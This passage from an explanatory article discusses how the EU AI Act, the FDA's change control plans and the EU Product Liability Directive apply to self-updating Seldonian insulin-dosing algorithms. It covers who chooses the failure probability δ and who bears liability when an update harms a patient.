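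The AI Act (2024) adds duties on risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity for high-risk AI, including AI in medical devices that need a notified body's review. Manufacturers must test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. A δ could serve as one of these thresholds, although the Act doesn't give a number. The Act also has something close to a change control plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes the manufacturer specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't trigger a new assessment under the Act.

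These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published guidance on change control plans for software, aiming to bring national rules closer together, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

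### Who chooses, and who answers for a failure?

Thomas and colleagues let the user choose the harm measure and δ, the maximum acceptable probability of failure, and make the designer responsible for staying within that limit. An authorized plan would give the user less freedom, because the manufacturer has to set the criteria for passing before the FDA reviews them and can't test every harm measure a doctor might invent.

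A more practical arrangement would be for the manufacturer to propose a short list of harm measures and a maximum δ, and for the regulator to review them. The doctor would then choose from the list and set a range for each patient within outer limits. Without those limits, a doctor who widened the range to give the algorithm more room could unknowingly weaken the test, because dangerous settings in the range make the old policy easier to beat.

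The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users on the label that the device has an authorized plan, what has changed, and how well the current version performs. It also asks manufacturers whether users will be able to refuse an update. For a Seldonian algorithm, patients should hear in plain terms how often the software may choose settings that cause more low glucose, and that nobody can tell in advance whether their own settings will do so.

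A failure within the allowed probability δ can still injure someone, and the manufacturer can't dismiss it as expected. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety as updates go out and to track adverse events. The controller, the sensor and the pump could each be at fault when a patient's blood sugar drops severely, and the special controls require the controller's manufacturer to agree with the makers of connected devices on who reports problems, handles complaints and investigates. The special controls don't assign any of these duties to the doctor who chose the range. Neither the special controls nor the FDA's guidance on change plans settles who compensates the patient.

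The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) covers software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts judging whether a product is defective have to consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer might argue that an update isn't a defect if its risk of failure is within the stated δ. The patient could reply that people are entitled to expect new settings to be no more dangerous than the old ones, and that the manufacturer chose to accept a 5% failure rate.

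Patients have had some say in how the FDA approaches AI. Its Patient Engagement Advisory Committee discussed AI devices in October 2020 and recommended ways to build patients' trust in them. Choosing δ requires a more specific discussion with patients, because a smaller δ lowers the risk but means a longer wait for an update. Someone who has frequent lows on their current settings might prefer the higher risk, while someone who is doing fairly well might choose to wait.
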